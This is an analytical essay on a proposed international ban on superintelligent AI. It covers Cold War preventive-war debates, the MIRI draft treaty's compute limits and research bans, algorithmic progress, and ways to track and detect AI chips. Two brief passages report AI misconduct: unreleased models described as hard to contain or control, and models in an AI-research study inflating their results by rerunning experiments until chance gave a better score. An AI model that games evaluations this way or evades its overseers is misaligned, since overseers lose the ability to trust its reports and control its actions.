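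By the spring of 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia, Russell was less hopeful. His harshest statement on the subject is a letter of 5 May to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille (listed in the Russell archive as *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*). He did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected them to overrun Western Europe and send most of its educated people to labour camps, and thought the region might be "lost to civilization for centuries", but he still believed that war would be worthwhile.

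Russell nevertheless preferred to wait. Military strategists had told him that the West would be stronger in a few years and that Russia would still have no atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, less than sixteen months after he wrote. Choosing the best moment to threaten a rival requires estimating how long the rival needs to build its own weapon, and the experts Russell trusted badly overestimated this.

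In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, the choices were war before it had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, which he denied. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who later became Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, also remembered it as a call for a nuclear attack. Perkins notes that Russell was answering a question about Britain's chances of surviving another war, and that he actually recommended strengthening Western defences.

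Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1953 he dismissed the story that he had supported preventive atomic war as "a Communist invention". After Marseille published the letter in 1954, Russell said he had forgotten holding such views, and in 1959 he told the BBC that the charge was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He explained that you could not threaten war unless you were prepared to have your bluff called. Perkins finds it believable that Russell had forgotten one letter, but not that he had forgotten a policy he had argued for so often and had acknowledged in print as late as 1951. He suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, wanted to draw attention away from what the letter said.

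### Calls to attack

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, described something closer to today's proposals. In a memorandum of January 1946, included in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, he wrote that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would not let any country make atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally they trusted completely. They would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before it could threaten the United States. Groves presented this as what realism would require, not as a plan he expected the government to follow. Like the MIRI draft's Protective Actions, his attacks would have been aimed at a forbidden programme, not at conquering a country, though he would have exempted the United States and its friends.

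John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, advocated attacking the Soviet Union without setting any condition it could meet to avoid war. When a friend spoke of bombing the Russians tomorrow, he supposedly replied "why not today?" and added that if it was to be today, he wanted it done a few hours earlier. The quotation comes from a magazine article published shortly after his death in 1957, so the exact words are uncertain. Blitz uses it as his example of real advocacy of preventive war.

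Some serving officers also supported preventive war. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, reasoned that bombers would usually get through, so the only defence was to destroy them first. He had already written, in an official study of the air war against Japan, that an enemy commits an act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". By this definition, an attack on the Soviet Union would count as self-defence. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) reports that a board evaluating the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its traditional idea of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked those paragraphs for the president's attention and did not argue against them.

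In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation". The State Department disowned the speech. Days later Major General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week if someone gave him the order. The head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

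Like Anderson, supporters of a ban on ASI treat building a dangerous technology as an act of aggression. But Anderson had to assume that the Soviet Union would use its bombs, while Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on a government's intentions. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the case for stopping construction is stronger for ASI than it was for the Soviet bomb.

### Why Washington rejected preventive war

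American planners had good military reasons to hesitate. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might also unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs then assumed in their emergency war plan that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have occupied much of Western Europe.

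President Truman gave a more general reason in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." His officials made the fullest case against preventive war in NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. The chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior* recounts how Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote the review between February and April 1950. NSC-68 called for a huge military build-up, but Nitze's team expected that atomic attacks alone would not make the Kremlin surrender or stop it from dominating most of Europe and Asia.

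Nitze's team also expected a surprise attack to be "morally corrosive" for Americans, many of whom would doubt that their government had honestly tried every peaceful alternative. Such doubts would be even more common in Western Europe, whose help the United States would need to build a new order after the war. Military victory would therefore bring the United States little closer to winning the political contest. The team did accept pre-emption, and wanted American forces to strike before a Soviet attack landed if they could see it coming.

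In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race became unbearable, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment. In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, objected that this went against everything the country stood for.

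In August 1954 Eisenhower told reporters that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed preventive war, and his government formally rejected it later that year. He had asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominating the other side was achievable or safe.

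Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. The strategist Bernard Brodie, writing in 1959, remembered it as a "live issue" for a small but earnest minority. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that such thinking was much more common, especially in the Air Force, and that officials kept returning to the question of what to do as their nuclear advantage shrank. Gentile agrees that the idea influenced planning, and thinks Truman's memoirs make the government of the late 1940s sound more committed to deterrence than it was.

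Perkins reads too much into the secret war plan Broiler, citing it as proof that the Pentagon favoured a surprise attack. Gentile describes it mainly as a plan for a rapid atomic offensive in a future war, and having such a plan is different from recommending war. Trachtenberg's evidence and Eisenhower's letter are stronger, because they show people in authority asking whether to start a war, though none of them persuaded a president.

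### What non-proliferation shows

Russell's three alternatives did not include the actual outcome, in which the Soviet Union got the bomb, Britain followed in 1952, and the rival blocs have since coexisted without a nuclear war. If the West had followed the advice in his letter to Marseille, it would have accepted the ruin of Western Europe to avoid a war that has not happened. Critics of an enforced halt can reasonably take this as a warning, since Russell and von Neumann were at least as clever as anyone now predicting catastrophe.

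But we can't infer much about the size of the risk from one good outcome. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1949, the chance of avoiding it for all 77 years would have been about 46%. At 2% a year it would have been 21%, and at 5% about 2%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was almost certain within a decade or two, but weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year. People who credit luck also cite incidents such as one in October 1962, when the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships and another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

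Yudkowsky also cites this period as evidence that a ban would not need a worldwide tyranny. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, and nobody has to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. Yudkowsky claims only that governments "greatly slowed" the spread compared with the gloomier forecasts, "for some decades, at least".

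The history refutes the claim that controlling a dangerous technology always requires tyranny, though the controls may not deserve all the credit. Many countries that could have built a bomb decided they did not need one because the United States had promised to defend them. Russell had suggested something like this in October 1945, as a less ambitious alternative to his confederation. America would keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that joined it and agreed not to make bombs. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* adds that Washington relied on arms control, coercion and even threats of preventive war, and suggests that it exaggerated the danger. The non-proliferation regime needed no world state, but its members did use force, and from 1981 on some governments bombed nuclear programmes.

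The regime also required less of the strongest countries than a ban on ASI would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, so the United States and the Soviet Union could support it without giving up anything they had. An ASI ban would stop the leading countries along with everyone else. In this respect the Baruch Plan, which failed, is the closer precedent. Supporters can answer that no government yet has an ASI to give up. They can also answer that leaders who believed ASI would kill them would not want it, whereas Stalin wanted the bomb in 1946 because he expected it to make him safer.

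Historians would warn against relying too heavily on either precedent. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, observes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which disappoints officials looking for lessons they can use. But one difference between the bomb and ASI does not depend on a close reading of the documents. Governments could learn from failures to stop the bomb. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. If Yudkowsky is right about ASI, the first one that inspectors missed would kill everyone, so nobody could improve the inspections afterwards.

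## The line the ban draws: training limits and forbidden research

An enforceable ban on ASI must define violations in terms that inspectors can check. Article I of the MIRI draft contains only a general promise that Parties will "not engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the promise is this broad because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so a developer could cross it by accident. Articles II, IV and VIII turn this promise into limits on computing and restrictions on research.

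### Three limits and a presumption

Article IV forbids Parties to carry out or allow any training run above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training done after a model's main training. Smaller runs still need permission if they exceed 10^22 FLOP. Below that, developers can train models without telling anyone.

The draft also lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without declaring them. At full rated speed, a cluster of 16 performs about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second (16 × 990 trillion). Dividing each limit by that rate gives the time the cluster would need to reach it.

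| Limit in FLOP | Rule above the limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Developers need permission and may use only approved techniques | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | No post-training | 73 days |
| 10^24 | No training at all, except by special authorisation | 2 years |

A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to pass 10^22 by accident, and someone with an undeclared cluster would have to run it for two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming that the chips are busy half the time but work twice as fast, because they use 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

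The 10^23 FLOP limit is mainly a response to existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop people from changing them much.

A developer who wants to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first give the Coalition Technical Body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of how much computing the run will use. Inspectors representing the United States and China then check on site that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the Technical Body's list of approved techniques. Either country can refuse permission. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also authorise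 runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objects.

The definition of a training run doesn't specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, the owner of 16 H100s could train a downloaded model for a week, stop just short of 10^22 FLOP and start again. After 73 days the model would have received as much post-training as the draft allows anyone, without any inspector hearing of it. Negotiators could easily fix the wording, but checking the total on an unmonitored cluster would be much harder.

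Article II, like Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create ASI, so inspectors don't have to prove what the developer intended or that the finished model could destroy humanity.

The presumption would also apply to people with harmless aims. A drug company that trained a protein model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without asking permission would count as trying to build ASI, and Article II includes no way to rebut this. Special authorisation protects only those who request it first, which a country outside the agreement cannot do. The presumption covers only the training limits, however, so a laboratory caught doing forbidden research would not automatically count as pursuing ASI.

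### Computing as a stand-in for ability

Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited the computing used for training. Article II uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers can't lower the count by switching number formats.

A numerical limit leaves governments less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerous AI". In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues set their cap below the amount of computation developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Their precedent for this is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens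 of large warships.

The comparison with warships and bombs is imperfect, because a 150-kiloton bomb is as destructive now as it was in 1974, while training with 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model every year as researchers find better methods.

### How fast the forbidden run shrinks

The usual estimate of this improvement comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a paper by the research group Epoch AI. It examined 231 models and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which Scher and colleagues round to three.

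If the computing needed to train a model falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 81 in four years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would then take about 1.2 × 10^22, or nine days on 16 H100s. A few months later it would take less than 10^22, and developers could train it without permission, even though the limits were meant to prevent it.

The real rate may be much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by a member of MIRI's governance team, estimated how fast the computing needed to reach a given ability falls once one model has reached it. Depending on how the data for 2023 to 2025 are averaged, it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Epoch AI's figure covers only a model's main training, whereas this one also includes gains from post-training and from existing models, whose output developers can use to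 train smaller ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a model released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training computing. The paper's overall estimate was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two unusually inefficient models had produced the result. Removing both lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× per year and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3× per year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

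Other measurements are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a factor of about three a year from the falling price of using models, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the figure at about 1.6 when the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same. The table shows how much the choice of measurement matters.

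| Yearly reduction | Time on 16 H100s, after one year, for the work of 10^24 FLOP | Time until that work needs no permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 457 days | 9.8 years |
| 3 times | 244 days | 4.2 years |
| 20 times | 37 days | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 12 days | 1.1 years |

The best evidence that small hidden clusters are less dangerous than this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had found that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models one at a time to measure the effect of each. They could account for a gain of less than 100 times at that scale, even with a generous allowance for methods they had not tested. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These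 are the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If new methods also help mainly at large scale, someone with 16 chips will gain less from them than a big laboratory will. But the largest model in the study had only about 29 million parameters, far fewer than a model that 16 H100s could train in a week, so the study is weak support for leaving such clusters alone.

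The Technical Body can respond to progress by lowering the limits. Its director-general can do this immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. As the limits fall, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect to become quite difficult below about a hundred chips. If progress continued long enough, home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider it wrong to monitor those.

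The Strict Threshold may already be too high. Scher and colleagues chose it with the methods of mid-2025 in mind. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026, sixteen months later, would achieve as much as a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP with those methods, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. If efficiency grows 20-fold each year, the same run would match one of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

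### Restricted research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but they don't see how the training limits could last without them. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts ways of training AI across many scattered machines, which would let developers avoid monitored data centres. Finally, it restricts work on better AI chips and how to manufacture them, because more efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide.

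A division of the Technical Body would sort this research into two classes. Scientists could continue Controlled Research as long as their government monitored it and made it available for review. Banned Research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The division could move the boundary between the two classes as circumstances changed. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities towards ASI.

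The ban would have to cover sudden jumps as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors would have little warning of another such jump. More are probably possible, since people learn from far less data than today's AI systems need.

The Whitelist helps to enforce the research ban. If the code for a training run contained an unfamiliar method, inspectors would know that someone had probably done forbidden research. This works only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so the ban otherwise depends on watching researchers.

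American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Courts have never settled whether this is compatible with freedom of speech. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. The precedent also makes the proposal look easier than it is, because a few government projects held most of the relevant knowledge in 1946, whereas thousands of people in private companies now know how to build frontier AI.

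### Vague terms, lost benefits and other routes

Lawyers could object that Article VIII is too vague to obey. It covers any method that would "significantly" increase abilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed, and researchers often can't tell whether a method would do this until they have tried it. The draft also permits research on scientific discovery, but a system that is good at science in general might be good at AI research too. Scher and colleagues admit that even their definition of AI may be too broad. It could include a spellchecker, but they kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for methods that technically weren't machine learning.

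Under the proposal, the research division would answer questions and settle doubtful cases, much as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for American nuclear secrets. That would work tolerably for a company with lawyers, but less well for a student who publishes a method and then learns that it was forbidden under a definition that officials can change. The training limits don't have this problem, which is a good reason to let only those limits trigger the presumption about ASI.

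A second objection is that the ban would deprive the world of much useful AI. People could keep using existing models, so they would lose only the better ones that would have followed. That loss looks larger now than it did in 2025. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would outweigh it. Readers who put the risk far lower will think the ban gives up too much. Special authorisation for safe projects will reassure them only if they trust both Washington and Beijing not to block a rival's project for commercial reasons.

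Finally, someone might build ASI with few chips. Researchers have long tried to copy the structure of the brain, evolve programs or write out rules of reasoning by hand. None of these approaches has matched modern machine learning, but Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". The Technical Body could restrict research in these fields too, but the work might take only a few people with ordinary computers, and inspectors could easily miss it. Such a breakthrough would be at least as dangerous without a ban, though.

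### Whether a limit on training comes too late

Most of the draft's technical rules cover developing new models, not running existing ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be enough only if governments acted before anyone had trained a dangerous model. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of developing better AI, governments would have to control its use as well. In August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously have such abilities.

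By November 2026 people inside the leading companies were less confident. More than two dozen sources told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that in internal tests the unreleased models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. None of the unreleased models had yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

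The draft would let the owners keep running such models, including any that were already dangerous. It would prevent them from training the models much further, because it would limit post-training runs to 10^23 FLOP. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the Strict Threshold. If that is right, the largest permitted post-training run would add only 0.01% to that total.

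The evidence on whether AI can do AI research is conflicting. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable achieved nothing useful. Both exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models that already knew of the technique still failed to match it. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating the whole process, but that progress had been "exceptionally fast".

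Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a similar weakness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found rapid gains on tasks that a computer can mark. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

Models can still speed up research that people direct. METR examined this at Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence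 that METR had found most informative. But Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

These findings are compatible, since a model that can't complete a research project alone may still save a researcher a great deal of time. For the ban, the time saved may matter more than whether a model can work alone. If AI help doubled the pace at which researchers improve their methods, the compute needed for a given result would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and training that takes 10^24 FLOP today would need no permission after 2.1 years instead of 4.2. A ban would slow this progress by ending the largest experiments, but it would do less about small ones. Owen and Bye gave each model 3,000 chip-hours. On H100s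 at full speed, that is about 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips could perform in eight days. That total covered many separate runs, so no single run would have needed permission under the draft.

Article VIII would forbid this research whether a person or an AI did it, but AI would make the rule harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can tell whether a data centre is training a new model much more easily than what an existing model is working on. To stop AI from doing forbidden research, inspectors might have to read some of users' prompts and its answers.

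By the drafters' test, then, a limit on training is probably no longer enough. It would still prevent the next, larger generation of models, but a ban adopted now should also restrict who may run the strongest existing models and for what. Governments could do this fairly easily while a few companies hold the only copies, but once a developer publishes a model, anyone with enough chips can run it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best freely downloadable model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that gap persists, people will be able to download models with the cyber skills of today's best public ones by the middle of 2027.

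## Finding and monitoring the chips

Inspectors can enforce the limits on training only if they know where the chips are. The MIRI draft therefore sets up a system (mainly in Articles V, VI, VII and X) to track AI chips from manufacture to destruction. A government that wanted to comply could probably find most of the chips on its own territory, but proving to a rival that it had done so would be much harder.

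### From the factory to the destruction certificate

Monitoring would begin at the plants that make the chips. Inspectors would follow the main processor and its high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly into servers, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This looks feasible because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only three firms produce the memory. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain. The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

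Parties could normally sell chips to one another if the Coalition Technical Body tracked the sale, but the Body would normally refuse sales to non-Parties. Sales of chip-making machines, even between Parties, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory can produce chips for many years. Anyone moving chips would have to give fourteen days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

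Each Party would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find every covered chip cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared site. It would also send the Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A broken chip would count as working until officials had supervised and certified its destruction, so nobody could write off a chip and secretly repair it.

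The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in the draft's Appendix D. Governments would start with the largest clusters and reach those of more than 100 H100-equivalents by day 100, but would take two years to find those of 16 to 100. Many honest governments would therefore miss the deadline. Few chips would go unmonitored as a result, since most are in a small number of large facilities, but a treaty that may lead to military action should not put states in breach when they are trying to comply.

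### Checking what a declared chip is doing

Article VII requires continuous checks that nobody is using declared chips for forbidden training. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. This fallback is costly but reliable, and it is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect monitoring known chips to work.

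Most chip owners would want to keep using their chips for inference, which means running existing models. Scher and colleagues note that training, at least with 2025 methods, requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Chips connected by slow cables could therefore run an old model but not train a new one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which is based on about a week of work, suggests that current prototypes of checks meant to limit chips to inference would probably be ineffective. This is because in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, much of the work is itself inference and needs little communication between chips.

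Electricity use can also help reveal training. During training, chips calculate, pause to exchange results and start again, so a data centre's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that tracks this rhythm using a meter outside the chips, and found that it can distinguish training from inference. They also estimated what it would cost an operator to hide the signal. However, they tested the detector on simulated power data, and it has yet to be shown to work in real data centres with uncooperative owners.

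Chips would be easier to find and monitor if they reported their own location and activity, or worked only with permission. Today's chips are not secure enough for this. A software update could add location checks to many of them, but owners could decline to install it, and a capable state could probably defeat it. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security that developing controls able to withstand a competent state afraid of being caught would take two to five years. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Once the controls were developed, manufacturers would need more time to produce secure chips or refit old ones.

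In March 2026 MIRI still described secure chips as a good subject for research. One design it summarised would attach a second, simpler computer to each AI chip to monitor it. For now, Scher and colleagues see no feasible alternative to gathering the chips where inspectors can reach them, except destroying them all. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about verification in general. It found workable approaches even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but it also called for early research to reduce costs and security concerns.

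### How small a hidden site can be

A determined violator would try to keep some chips out of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concluded that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as dangerous AI needs less computing power. Inspectors can monitor known chips individually no matter how few a violator needs, but a hidden site with fewer chips is harder to notice.

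Cooling equipment makes large data centres recognisable in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually has cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or a supermarket. Joshua Clymer's experimental image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The table lists these signs alongside Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard each size is to find and the dates by which they want monitoring to begin.

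| H100-equivalents | Signs visible from outside | Difficulty of finding it | Monitoring begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large buildings and power lines | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Distinctive cooling equipment | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | Almost none; fits in a shipping container | Possibly quite hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | Almost none | Hard | Within 2 years |

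These judgements are less certain for sites that someone is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They note that their 10,000 threshold for satellite detection rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Even a hidden cluster of 1,000 could finish a forbidden training run in about twelve days.

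Sales records can reveal who has chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster, if one exists. Satellites would almost certainly spot a site anywhere near that size. But inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue, which covers only large data centres, gives locations for about 15% of the chips.

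Some records are also false. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. According to Epoch AI, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro, in an indictment, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary, which sent them on to China. Owners of smuggled chips who don't intend to build superintelligence might still hide them from inspectors to avoid trouble. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy chips or compensate people who hand them in, which might uncover many of the smuggled ones. An amnesty would probably help too.

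### Small clusters and the power grid

Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters than satellites can. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether American authorities could use these records to find clusters of 16 H100s, the largest the MIRI draft exempts from declaration. With cooling, 16 chips draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as twenty households. That would stand out in a home and in most businesses, which use less power when they are closed.

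Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they ran up to 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The provincial utility compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

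But about 235,000 American sites use so much electricity that 16 more chips might go unnoticed. Parshall therefore calculates how many of these sites inspectors would have to visit at random to catch someone training a model across many small clusters. If inspectors visit a fraction f of the sites and the violator uses k of them, the chance of missing every cluster is (1 − f)^k.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 clusters to finish within two years. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of the sites, or roughly 2,650 a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance, compared with the roughly 30,000 that American workplace-safety inspectors make.

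Smaller violations are harder to catch because there are fewer clusters to find. The smallest run in Parshall's results is ten times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. By the same formula, a run at the threshold, 10^24 FLOP, would need two clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 90,000 visits a year. Finding one of the clusters might not prove a violation, since a single cluster of this size would be legal. Inspectors would still have to show that its chips were working with others elsewhere.

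MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* replies that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that someone among the technicians visiting them or others involved would probably talk. It also predicts that the initial round-up will leave few chips to hide. Parshall's figures support the first point for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which could take nearly 34,000 clusters that stay within the draft's limits. But a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 15, which a handful of people could look after. If training methods keep improving, small runs will become more dangerous, and the argument based on the number of sites will weaken.

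*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that small clusters could also be found through whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip, even if a developer split its computing among many sites. It proposes asking data-centre suppliers for information as well, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, and leaves out sites that generate their own power. American officials could probably rely on the results when looking for a private company breaking American law. But Chinese officials could not rely on them if they suspected the American government itself, and American officials would have the same problem in China. A government can therefore search its own territory for small clusters far more thoroughly than its rivals can from abroad.

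### Inspections and false alarms

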